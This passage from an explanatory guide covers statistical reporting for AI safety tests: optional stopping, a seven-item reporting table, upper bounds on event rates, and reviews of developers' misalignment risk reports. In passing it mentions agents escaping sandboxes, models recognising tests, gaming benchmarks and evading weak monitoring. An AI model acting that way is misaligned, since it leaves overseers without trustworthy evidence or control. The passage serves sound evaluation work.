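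Stopping when the results look good can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and a team runs batches of 300, rerunning whenever a batch contains a failure. Each batch has a 4.9% chance of containing no failures, but the chance of getting such a batch within five tries is 22%. If the team reports only that batch, the rule of three will appear to exclude the true rate. A small change to the prompt between batches doesn't justify leaving out the earlier ones unless the team has good evidence that the change fixed the problem.

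### A reporting minimum

Readers can check most of these problems if a test report contains seven items. The table fills them in for an imaginary test that found nothing:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts and runs | 500 prompts, 60 runs each; the team fixed both numbers in advance |
| Sampling settings | Exact model version, system prompt, temperature 1, full vocabulary |
| Token budget | 200,000 tokens per run; 3% of runs reached the limit |
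| Judge error | Caught 45 of 50 planted events; a person reviewed all 12 flags and confirmed none |
| Hits against attempts | No prompts failed within 1, 10 or 60 attempts |
| Upper bound | 0.018% per run, at 95% confidence |
| Deployment volume | 10 million runs a month, so up to about 1,800 events |

A report should give the number of distinct prompts as well as the total number of runs, because 30,000 runs of 500 prompts carry less information than 30,000 runs of different prompts. It should also give the source of the prompts and the number of runs that crashed or returned nothing. A rate means little without a relevant denominator, as the very different rates from Anthropic's two transcript searches showed.

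Nobody can repeat a test without knowing its sampling settings. Broadwater and Broadwater recorded a temperature of 0.2 and a limit of 768 tokens per reply, but they left other settings at the provider's defaults and did not record the exact model revision or hardware. They did check that their two sets of runs were separate. Only 181 of the 28,470 Qwen responses that could be matched between the sets were identical, so the provider was not simply returning stored answers.

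For agents, the token budget can matter as much as the number of runs, since success at escaping a sandbox rose steadily as the token budget increased. Reporting the share of runs that reached the token limit helps readers judge whether a larger budget might have changed the result.

Judge error should be reported as two numbers, one for missed events and one for false alarms. The people searching the records can also miss whole groups of runs. Anthropic used an AI agent for its first search so that it could disclose incidents quickly. It discovered that the search had missed a set of runs only when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR.

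The curve of hits against attempts lets readers compare models at the number of attempts that matters to them, since the models' rankings can change as attempts increase.

Reporting an upper bound on the event rate makes a clean result a testable claim. In the example, the rule of three gives a bound of 0.010%. A correlation of 0.01 between runs of the same prompt raises it to 0.016%, and allowing for a judge that misses a tenth of events raises it to 0.018%. The correlation can't be estimated from runs with no events, so the report has to state it as an assumption. Multiplying the final bound by the deployment volume gives a limit of 1,800 events a month, which shows whether the test was large enough for its purpose. That limit might be acceptable for rude replies but not for attacks on other companies.

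### What developers publish

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 would have met only part of this standard because it left out the number of harmful responses.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, addresses a broader question than any single test can answer. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) bases its argument on eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere and that Anthropic doesn't know about. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, the company raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

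Repeated runs can support such a claim only indirectly. Anthropic notes, among other limitations, that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular situations that are hard to find. More runs under the same conditions wouldn't solve either problem.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This second criticism raises the same problem as the judge's miss rate, because a reassuring assessment is weak evidence of safety unless we know how often the same methods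 would detect a dangerous model.

METR had raised a similar concern in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clearly presented but questioned how sensitive the alignment assessment was, and pointed to misaligned behavior that the assessment had missed.

The October review was a fairly light check. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. They say Anthropic redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outside readers couldn't have reached the same judgment.

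Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can verify or falsify. She adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret when training may have taught the models to game the benchmarks. The seven items would give outsiders something to check after release, though they wouldn't remove that doubt. If the imaginary developer's monitoring confirmed 5,000 events in the first month, but the report had allowed for 1,800, then either the test had missed something or the deployed model was facing conditions different from those in the test.
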